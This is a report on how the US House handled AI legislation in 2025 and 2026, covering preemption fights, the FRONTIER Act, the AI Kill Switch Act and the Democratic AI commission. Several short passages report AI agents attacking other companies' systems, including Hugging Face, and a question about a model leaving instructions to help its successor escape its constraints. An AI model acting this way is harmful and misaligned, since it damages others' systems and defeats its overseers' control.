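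The package avoids the same disputes that the report avoided. It would fund, organize and advise, and its penalties fall mainly on people who use AI to commit crimes. The lawmakers who wrote it presented it as proof that serious bipartisan policymaking was still possible. Agreement was possible because nearly everything in the package already had support from both parties.

Combining the proposals created a new difficulty because the package went to seven committees, while a small bill on AI education might go to one or two. GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists Science, Space, and Technology first, followed by Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight and Government Reform, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means. The Speaker set no deadline, and the bill was still in the Science Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026).

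Unless party leaders step in, any of the seven chairs can delay the whole package. The package may have helped Lieu and Obernolte mainly by giving others a ready-made text to take parts from. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, incorporated several bipartisan bills on the same subjects, including the CREATE AI Act, now sponsored by Obernolte, and Lieu's AI Grand Challenges Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

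These bills will have to start again under a Democratic majority in January 2027, but that will be less of a setback for them than for most bills, because they have sponsors from both parties and several have already been through a committee.

### Returning to the unsettled questions

Both leaders of the task force have since worked on questions that its report left open. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had not been on the task force, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The time limit, a compromise that the 2024 report didn't recommend, would give companies a temporary national rule and force Congress to revisit the question. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

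On 23 July, seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its cosponsors included Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who had also served on the task force. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, and would place lighter duties on smaller companies. The audit and reporting requirements go well beyond the voluntary standards in the package Obernolte had introduced three months earlier.

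Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different bill on frontier AI the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

By then Lieu was also working on AI through his own party's commission, and the two men no longer had a shared body where they could agree on one text. Each still found a partner in the other party. The task force may have helped them do so, since its members had spent most of 2024 learning the subject together, but a simpler explanation for why both men now wanted binding rules is that the technology advanced rapidly after 2024.

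## How did the Republican majority handle AI in 2025 and 2026?

Republicans began the 119th Congress in January 2025 in control of the House, the Senate and the White House. A bipartisan report on AI had come out less than three weeks earlier. House Republican leaders spent much of the next year trying unsuccessfully to override state AI laws. They left other AI legislation to the standing committees, and the House went home for the 2026 midterms without voting on safety rules for the companies that build advanced AI.

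### The task force lapses

Johnson and Jeffries could have renewed the AI task force with a second joint announcement like the one House Speaker Johnson's office (2024) published. On the day the task force's report came out, members were still discussing with Johnson whether to continue, according to Axios (2024). Two weeks later, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025), Obernolte called the report "a giant to-do list for future Congresses" and said the task force was ready to lead the work.

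In Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (February 2025), Obernolte said he had been surprised by how many committees had a claim on AI and would love to see the task force return as a select committee, a stronger body. Ami Bera, a California Democrat who had served with him, said members of both parties had hoped for much the same. The leader of either party could support the idea, but creating a select committee required a House vote, which only the majority leadership could schedule.

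The standing committees resisted a select committee on AI, as they had resisted Pelosi's climate committee. Obernolte told Axios (2025) that they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away," which he denied. He said he didn't care if two or three committees received each bill, as long as the House had a "nucleus" to get legislation started. According to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*, he would have accepted a working group or a new task force instead.

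Speaker Johnson did not create a successor to the AI task force. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025) reported that in late May, Don Beyer said Republicans and Democrats were still "encouraging" Johnson to set one up. Beyer also said all 24 task force members had endorsed 14 bills. The sponsors had reintroduced them, but no committee had taken them up, which he blamed on the time the House was spending on the budget. The task force had left these bills out of its report because members disagreed about wording, so their support may have been weaker than Beyer's account suggested.

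In December 2025 Jeffries announced a Democratic commission on AI and said that Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, called House Republicans "largely MIA" on AI that year, according to her office's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). "Abandoned" is a fair word for Johnson's decision but not for Republicans in general, since Obernolte had publicly pressed for a successor. Lofgren's charge is also too broad, because Republican leaders had worked hard on AI in 2025, mainly on stopping states from regulating it.

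### The case for the standing committees

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted his committee to lead on AI. At an April 2025 hearing, he argued that its jurisdiction ran from energy to telecommunications to health care and that "AI touches it all," according to the committee's *Energy and Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on AI and American Global Competitiveness*.

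The task force's own advice supported him. If existing regulators should handle AI in their industries, it makes sense for the committees that oversee those regulators to write the law. A standing committee can also report a bill to the House, which another task force could not have done.

This case depends on the chair wanting to act, and it is weakest for general-purpose models, which no industry regulator covers. Guthrie's most visible AI legislation concerned electricity. He and other Republicans had questioned whether data centers needed a federal law, but in April 2026 they scheduled a hearing on bills to protect households from higher power costs. E&E News' *Republicans pivot to action on data center power costs* described this as the first time the party's leadership had united behind concrete proposals on the subject. That June, Guthrie said he wanted to write into law a pledge by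 companies to pay for their own power (Quiñones 2026, *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation*).

Guthrie also set up a working group on data privacy in February 2025. John Joyce of Pennsylvania led it, and all nine members, including Obernolte, were Republicans. The group asked the public for advice on a national privacy law, including how such a law should treat state rules on AI. A one-party group could agree on a text more easily than the AI task force had, but any privacy bill would still need Democratic votes in the Senate.

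### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into their tax and spending bill. The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill, called a reconciliation bill, by a simple majority, while an ordinary bill to override state and local AI laws would have needed 60 votes, including at least seven from Democrats.

Supporters of the moratorium pointed to more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in state legislatures. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, warned that heavy regulation would hand leadership in AI to China, according to The Washington Times (2025). Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, called the moratorium a "giant gift to Big Tech" that would block laws already protecting people. Obernolte replied that states could still enforce any law that didn't single out AI, including their consumer protection laws. His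 reply left open what would happen to the laws states were busy passing specifically for AI, such as rules on automated hiring or chatbots.

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated it. The leadership had won a House majority for the moratorium only by combining it with tax cuts that nearly every Republican wanted, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members supported the moratorium itself.

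In June, Guthrie predicted that senators would probably shorten the moratorium (Mueller 2025, *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*). Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget from reconciliation bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Republicans who wanted that money for their states objected, and a last attempt to agree on a five-year version failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once his compromise had failed, but the moratorium clearly lacked a majority. The House accepted the bill without it two days later.

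Scalise and Cruz tried again that November with the NDAA. Republicans circulated several versions, one with language modeled on California's new AI law and others with narrower preemption, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*. Armed Services committee leaders were wary of adding any of them to a must-pass bill. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas defended the states' right to regulate, as did Republican senators such as Josh Hawley of Missouri. Massachusetts Democrats Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their party's senators to oppose the defense bill if it included a moratorium. Negotiators left preemption out of the bill.

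The cyber director and dozens of smaller proposals had become law through the NDAA because few people felt strongly enough to fight them. Preemption was so controversial that it gave opponents a reason to threaten the entire bill, and the Armed Services leaders did not want to risk a defense bill for another committee's priority.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft a national framework for Congress to enact. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so overriding them would take a court ruling or legislation. "The executive order asks us in Congress to get our act together," Obernolte said in *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), a news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished.

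The White House released its national AI framework on 20 March 2026. Johnson, Scalise and the Republican chairs of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science promised the same day to work "across the aisle" on a national law, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Their statement didn't name a bill or set a date. Having all three chairs sign it showed that the leadership would respect their claims to the subject, but it didn't settle which of them would write the bill.

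### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte didn't wait for the chairs. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, a text for public comment before formal introduction. Its other sponsors were Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. The main provisions, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, were:

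- **State laws.** The draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years.
- **Frontier developers.** Large developers would have to write and follow a plan for managing risks before releasing a new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the government.
- **A federal testing body.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration had founded as the AI Safety Institute, would get a basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its standards would stay voluntary.
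- **Workers and the public.** The draft would protect whistleblowers at AI companies, increase fines for AI-enabled fraud and have the government study AI's effect on jobs.

The first two provisions were the core of a bargain in which companies would follow one set of rules on building models and, in return, accept duties that no federal law imposed. Limiting preemption to development was an important concession because it left states more room to regulate how people use models. Houchin stressed that states and parents could still protect children, and Franklin said the draft built on the task force's work, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

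Few organized groups wanted the bargain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected to preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that had supported Lieu and Obernolte's package in April, also objected to it. The House Democratic commission declined to back the draft, and the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

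Scalise, who could have given the draft a path to the floor, told reporters on 9 June that he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chairman, Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He supported preemption but didn't say how long it should last or which state laws it should cover. Obernolte and Trahan both sat on the committee, so Scalise was deferring to its chairman over two of its members. He usually sent members to the chairman, and doing so here in effect blocked their draft because Guthrie had not taken it up.

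### What the Science Committee could agree on

The House Science Committee moved faster with smaller bills. On 25 June it approved ten, most of them unanimously. One would write the federal AI testing center into law, and another, the CREATE AI Act, would do the same for the shared computing resource for researchers. The committee approved both 29 to 0. Nearly all the others would direct NIST or the National Science Foundation to write voluntary guidelines, support training or collect information on AI flaws, according to Legis1.

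The unanimous vote for the testing center bill left its funding unsettled. The bill authorized $20 million a year, a fifth of the amount in Obernolte's June draft. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin of Texas, the committee's chair, favored more money but didn't want a higher amount to endanger the bill later, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

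The majority also limited what the committee could vote on. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use to also cover their effects on nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, so she didn't. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members shouldn't assume the committee would consider every idea. Lofgren said Republicans had struck down or barred several Democratic priorities. The final votes were nearly unanimous partly because the chair kept some proposals from reaching a vote.

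### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of their draft on the most powerful models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, Baeza Garcia reported. It would have relied mainly on disclosure and outside checks. Large developers would have had to submit to independent audits, report dangerous incidents and publish a framework describing how they manage danger, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk."

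Trahan wanted the Commerce Department in charge so that the public could see the work, rather than have it "buried inside the national security apparatus." The bill would have given regulators and the public more information, which they could use to demand stronger rules later, but it would not have required companies to get a license before releasing a model.

Separating this part from the draft won new support. Rep. Lori Trahan's office claimed endorsements from AI safety organizations and some in industry in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Her office's summary doesn't mention preemption. But in September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the Obernolte-Trahan measure as including three years of preemption and said this had made it unpopular with some Democrats. That description may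 combine the July bill with the June draft, but either way, the dispute over the draft continued after its sponsors moved on to the July bill.

### Pressure for votes in September 2026

House Democrats had no power to make AI executives testify, though Johnson or a Republican committee chair could arrange it. In August a group of Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. They also asked Johnson to call the heads of AI companies to testify.

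At the start of September, some House Republicans considered keeping the House in session longer than planned to finish the defense bill, not to work on AI, Wu (2026) reported in *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work*. Then AI safety became front-page news. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and researchers at leading companies warned that the technology could kill everyone. By 11 September Johnson had received a letter urging him to cancel the recess, Solender (2026) reported in *Scoop*. That weekend, the four largest AI labs endorsed slowing the development of their models.

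Johnson answered on television on 13 September, saying that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that companies could stop their own work whenever they liked. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution." Johnson said that the companies disagreed about guardrails, that Congress knew less than they did, and that the United States must not lose its edge over China. Not all members were asking for a moratorium. The FRONTIER Act would have required audits and reports, and the House would normally use Johnson's committees to turn such a bill into the solution he wanted. President Trump went further and called the alarm a "hoax."

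In one of two appeals to the leadership on 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led a letter to the leaders of both parties from seven Democrats and three Republicans (Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania). They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and asked the House to take up legislation immediately. They wrote that dozens of bipartisan bills had already come out of committee and that others were ready for committees to consider. Six of the ten signers had served on the 2024 task force, so a small group of its members could still act together.

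The other letter had more signatures, all from Democrats. Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides of California led it with Lieu and Trahan, and 107 House Democrats signed, about half of the party's members. They asked Johnson to cancel the seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. "The American people need action, not vacation," Liccardo said (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead, and it did.

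On 29 September Johnson joined Trump and technology executives at the White House. Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and promised to keep "steady hands at the wheel" but committed to no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The president and the companies signed a joint commitment that left each company responsible for its own safety and said that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time."

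### Agenda control or disagreement?

The AI measures that reached the House floor mostly avoided the question of how to regulate developers. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on deepfake images, the moratorium as part of the budget bill, and defense bills with provisions on the military's own use of AI. The bill on data center costs came up in the last week before the 2026 recess. The deepfake bill had nearly unanimous support, and the leadership backed the others.

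Members forced nine bills forward by discharge petition, none of them on AI, and the September campaign relied on letters and press conferences. The FRONTIER Act, less than eight weeks old, was probably too new for a petition, but a placeholder bill could have solved that problem. If every Democrat signed, a petition needed only about four Republicans, and five had either signed the Trahan-Beyer letter or sponsored a bipartisan AI bill with one of its signers: Obernolte, Franklin, Fitzpatrick, Houchin and Nathaniel Moran. But signing a petition against one's own leaders is far riskier politically than signing a letter, and Democrats hadn't agreed on a text. Only half of them had signed even the letter asking for votes.

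Agenda control best explains the fate of the less controversial bills. Members of both parties had approved the testing center and the research resource in committee with no votes against, and there was no comparable fight over them in the House, but leaders gave their time to other things. The same is true of the task force's successor, which members of both parties wanted but Johnson never created.

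Preemption failed because Republicans disagreed about it. House leaders used their power to advance it, putting the moratorium in a bill that nearly all Republicans felt they had to support. The bill passed the House by one vote, but the moratorium failed in the Senate, where Republicans were also divided. The attempt to put preemption in the NDAA failed before any vote. Agenda control alone does not explain these outcomes, because the leaders' own priority fared no better than the bills they ignored.

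Safety rules for developers faced both obstacles. Johnson and Scalise stopped the FRONTIER Act and its predecessor in the House by declining to give either a path to the floor. If the bills had reached a vote, each party might still have split. *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), which Lieu's office republished, reports that Democrats were divided over whether to court the technology industry or campaign against it. Some Republicans thought any federal mandate would help China.

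The Senate offers a partial test of how much the House leadership's control mattered, because the leadership had no control there and senators got no further. On the day of the White House meeting, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent that would require developers to give a new federal safety board access to their models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board too much power and that any federal standard must deal with state laws. He was negotiating his own, still unreleased AI bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Even a bill that passed the House would have needed the votes of 60 senators and the signature of the president, who thought a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed.

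So a House vote in September would probably not have produced a law that year, but it could have made the disagreement clearer. No committee had to decide how long preemption should last or what a developer should do after an accident, and most members faced the voters in November without having voted on either question.

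## What has the House Democratic commission on AI been able to do?

When House Republicans tried to override state AI laws in 2025, Democrats could vote no but had no AI policy of their own to offer. On 9 December 2025 Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy to develop one. Over the next year its leaders met companies, unions and researchers, and publicly opposed a bipartisan draft bill. They promised a policy framework by the end of 2026, but had not published it by early December.

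### Five leaders and few powers

Jeffries asked the commission to build expertise on AI with "the innovation community," other interested groups and the committees of jurisdiction. He invited every House Democrat to take part and promised "key roles" to those who had served on the 2024 bipartisan task force. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, one of the three co-chairs, said the commission would help shape the party's AI legislation, teach other House Democrats about the technology, and meet people from the industry and elsewhere (Fox, 2025, *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI*).

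The other co-chairs are Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Ted Lieu, who had co-led the bipartisan task force and was then vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone are ex officio co-chairs because they are the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, as Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) explained. They are in line to chair those committees in January 2027. Including them made a turf fight like John Dingell's over the first climate committee less likely, and it meant that two people who might soon control committee votes on AI would help write the party's plan.

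Six months earlier, Lieu (2025) had argued in an op-ed that Congress should turn the bipartisan task force into a select committee, which could question witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and employ its own staff. The task force had not discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, because in 2024 they "weren't really a thing yet." The commission could study agents, but it had none of the formal powers Lieu had asked for.

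The lack of subpoena power mattered in the summer of 2026, after AI agents attacked other companies' systems. In August, Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked AI executives to testify, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. The request did not come from the commission. In late September, three Democrats leading the party's AI work demanded that five technology executives provide information about the attacks, according to a news item listed in *Artificial Intelligence*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Without a subpoena, they had to rely on the executives' cooperation.

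The commission can't introduce or report bills. Its members can introduce bills as individuals, but until January these go to committees with Republican chairs. The commission has no Republican members, so an agreement within it doesn't bring any Republican votes. It also has no authority over Democrats who prefer a different plan. In June, for example, Lori Trahan sponsored a draft that its co-chairs opposed.

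### A year of meetings and letters

The co-chairs met Jeffries in early January, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In May they spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area and visited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the College of San Mateo and Stanford University. At Stanford they met Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology's effects on work. They also spoke to startup founders, labor experts and state officials. Rep. Josh Gottheimer said they returned with "a clearer picture" of what a federal framework should look like, but his office's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026) doesn't mention any policy they had settled on.

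Two letters to the commission were more specific. On 5 March the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of members who support unions, wrote to all five leaders. On 16 July the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, wrote to the three co-chairs. Another 29 groups signed the second letter, including consumer advocates, the AFL-CIO and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

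| Subject | Labor Caucus, March | Civil rights and consumer groups, July |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Stronger union and bargaining rights; protection from harmful uses of AI at work | Money for retraining and AI literacy |
| Discrimination | A ban on uses that infringe civil rights | Mandatory bias tests, including independent audits |
| Enforcement | Transparency and accountability, with few details | Lawsuits by individuals, and action by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
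| Copyright and data | Strong copyright protection | Limits on the personal data companies collect and keep |
| State AI laws | Oppose preemption | Leave preemption out of any bill |

The Labor Caucus also asked for labor representatives at any panel or event the commission held, and for frequent consultation with caucus members.

The most demanding request in the July letter was to write disparate impact liability into law, which lets people sue over a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. For example, if a company trained hiring software on its past hires, most of whom were white, the software might mark similar applicants as "qualified." A rejected applicant would probably never find evidence of intent, because there may have been none. The groups said the Trump administration was trying to eliminate this kind of liability.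 They wanted it to cover both the companies that build AI systems and those that use them.

Republicans would probably oppose most of these requests, so few could have become law in 2026. They were more useful as an early indication of what the party's allies would expect from a Democratic majority. The letters all took the same position on preemption, which differed somewhat from that of the co-chairs. In December 2025 Gottheimer had said that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs."

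### The complaint about industry ties

Criticism of the commission's leaders began the day Jeffries announced it. Shaw and Moore (2025) wrote in *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* that the leaders had some of the deepest ties to the technology industry of any House Democrats. On 8 January the Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that tracks corporate influence on government, and 11 other organizations asked Jeffries to appoint members with stronger records on protecting consumers and workers.

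Their letter made a different case against each of four leaders:

- Gottheimer, a former Microsoft employee, reportedly owned millions of dollars' worth of the company's stock. He had also sponsored a bill with Republican French Hill that would let financial companies test AI products under looser rules.
- Lofgren had received large donations from the industry over her career and had opposed an AI safety bill in California.
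- Lieu had opposed bills to limit the power of large technology companies and had warned against regulating AI too quickly.
- Foushee had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly "Innovation Agenda" for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats.

The letter didn't mention Pallone, but a Revolving Door Project researcher criticized him in The American Prospect (2025) for introducing a 2022 privacy bill that would have preempted state data protection laws. The researcher also predicted that the commission would legitimize Republican attempts to override state AI laws.

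Rep. Ted Lieu and Foushee responded in the Axios article on the letter, which Lieu's office republished. Lieu said the commission was focused on getting a federal AI standard through Congress, and that companies had to choose between rules from 17 states and rules from Congress. Foushee said the commission wanted AI to benefit all Americans and cited her own record on antitrust and civil rights. Neither addressed the stock or the donations. The article had no response from Gottheimer, whose record gave the critics their strongest case.

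Campaign money became a bigger issue as the midterms approached. Goldstein (2026) reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that the five leaders had received outsized support that election cycle from AI investors, executives and super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. He wrote that the spending seemed intended to shape the party's AI policy. That is a reasonable guess about the donors' aims, but it's weak evidence that the money influenced the members, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Lofgren also represents part of Silicon Valley, so she would probably hear a lot from technology companies whoever funded her campaigns.

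The leaders' actions in office are better evidence. In 2026 the co-chairs opposed a preemption proposal, contrary to the researcher's prediction. But many in the industry disliked that proposal too, so opposing it doesn't show much independence. Lieu's bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems is stronger evidence against the critics, at least in his case, because it would expose the largest AI companies to heavy fines.

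### Rejecting the June draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act, which would impose duties on frontier developers and, for three years, preempt state laws on developing AI models. The three co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it the same day, writing in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that "we do not support the discussion draft as it currently stands." They thanked both sponsors for their bipartisan effort but said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Lofgren and Pallone didn't sign the statement.

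The statement contained no specific objection. Five days later, Lieu told reporters that it was "terrific" to see members working on AI but that the draft left out many issues, according to Legis1. He also complained that Obernolte and Trahan had not built enough support before releasing it. "In Congress, you have to build a consensus," he said, Roll Call reported.

Lieu added that the commission's statement "only speaks for itself," not for the party's leaders or the wider caucus. Because he was a party leader, outsiders could easily miss this distinction, and Legis1 described the statement as pushback from the Democratic leadership. The distinction left Jeffries free to support a later version and Trahan free to continue. She told reporters the same day that she wouldn't have started "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan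 AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

In July, Lieu explained that his main objection to the draft was that it set a federal ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, instead of a floor, which lets them. The Hill's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026) reports that he called the ceiling "a little dangerous" because nobody knew what AI would look like in two or three years. He didn't rule out a ceiling, but said it would need a very strong federal standard that allowed for how fast AI was changing.

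The co-chairs' statement made it harder for Obernolte to present the draft as a deal with Democrats in general, but it probably wasn't what stopped the draft. Majority Leader Steve Scalise controlled the House schedule and had his own reasons not to bring it up.

Waiting made sense if Democrats expected to win the House, because they could then write the bill themselves. But the co-chairs passed up a chance to propose changes to the draft, which Obernolte and Trahan had published for comment. They instead rejected it as a starting point, seven months before they could hope to control a committee and without a text of their own. By September Lieu was urging a committee to take up a bipartisan bill on the most advanced models, though he still hadn't endorsed it.

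### The promised framework

At the same June press conference, Lieu promised that the commission would give Jeffries a proposed framework by the end of the year for a Democratic majority to use in 2027. In a television interview that September, Jeffries called it "an aggressive framework." The commission had not published it as of early December 2026, but the co-chairs may still meet the deadline by giving it to Jeffries privately.

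The Republican China Task Force, another party-only group in the minority, published 430 recommendations within five months of its launch. Many were already bills before Congress. The commission had a harder job because House Democrats disagree about AI, while Republicans largely agreed on China. A framework that satisfied both Gottheimer and the Labor Caucus might be too vague to guide a committee.

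Lieu's views suggest what it might contain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he was drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal floor. He has accepted the idea of preemption since at least December 2025, if Congress first sets a reasonable standard. A floor would displace only weaker state laws. That would give unions and civil rights groups most of what they wanted on preemption, though the July letter asked for no preemption language at all. Companies would get much less of what they wanted, because they would still have to follow stricter rules in some states.

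Trahan has since moved closer to Lieu's position. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November she published a summary, but not the text, of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws and preempt weaker ones. The co-chairs' opposition may have influenced her, but so may the election, which meant that a bill in 2027 would need a Democratic majority's support more than Scalise's.

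Other Democrats weren't waiting for the framework. Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party was preparing many bills on AI systems and data centers. If those bills arrive before the commission's framework, committee chairs will have to choose among them without it.

### Lieu's new post and the AI Kill Switch Act

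On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu by acclamation as caucus chair, the party's fourth-highest position in the House. He is the first Asian American to hold the post. The caucus chair runs the meetings of House Democrats and belongs to the leadership team that will set the House's agenda from January. This gives Lieu far more influence than co-chairing the commission did. Many other people will still be involved in choosing committee chairs and setting the floor schedule, and Lieu's colleagues haven't agreed to adopt his AI bills.

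He has promoted the AI Kill Switch Act, which he and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, more than any other bill. Like his April package with Obernolte, it is his own bill rather than the commission's. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (U.S. Congress, 2026). It went to the Homeland Security Committee, which neither Lofgren nor Pallone leads.

The bill covers only the largest systems. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing, at American cloud prices, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. For those systems, the law would work as follows:

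1. Companies would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the system. Rules from the Department of Homeland Security would be due 90 days after the bill became law.
2. A company would have to report a serious incident to the department within 15 days and keep the technical records.
3. The department could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Its response would depend on how severe the incident was.
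4. The government could fine a company up to $2 million a day, and ten times as much if it defied an emergency order.

Lieu argued in an op-ed that the government needed a procedure designed for such emergencies. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used an export control order to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it thought their safeguards against cyberattacks were too weak. Lieu called the order a "blunt trade instrument" with no options between doing nothing and a full shutdown. The bill would provide intermediate steps and a clear legal basis for using them.

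The bill might not have covered the incident that brought it the most publicity. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presented the bill as a response to that attack and the Anthropic case. But the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The attack began during an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model.

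If the revenue threshold applies to each system separately, a new model might also be exempt for its first year on the market, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The bill would also do little about open models, since a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Congress could fix the first two problems by changing the definitions, for example by counting a company's total AI revenue and covering systems it uses internally. Critics have also called kill switch proposals political theater and raised unresolved questions about liability, according to an October news item that Lieu's office listed.

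Safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI support the bill. Its requirement that a system can be turned off is easy to explain and much narrower than a general AI law, which probably helped Lieu find a Republican partner. In August he said Congress needed to pass it "this year," according to CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). After the election he said it could pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress begins.

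Lieu still needed Republican leaders to schedule a vote on the bill, because Speaker Johnson controls the House schedule until 3 January. The bill had not left committee by late November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, Lieu and Moran can reintroduce it in the next one, when a Democrat will chair the Homeland Security Committee.

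## Should the new House majority create a select committee on AI?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, so they will now decide whether AI should have its own House body, a decision Mike Johnson put off for two years. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 and will start by electing a Speaker, as Boggs (2026) reported in *Hakeem Jeffries poised to become first Black speaker of the House*.

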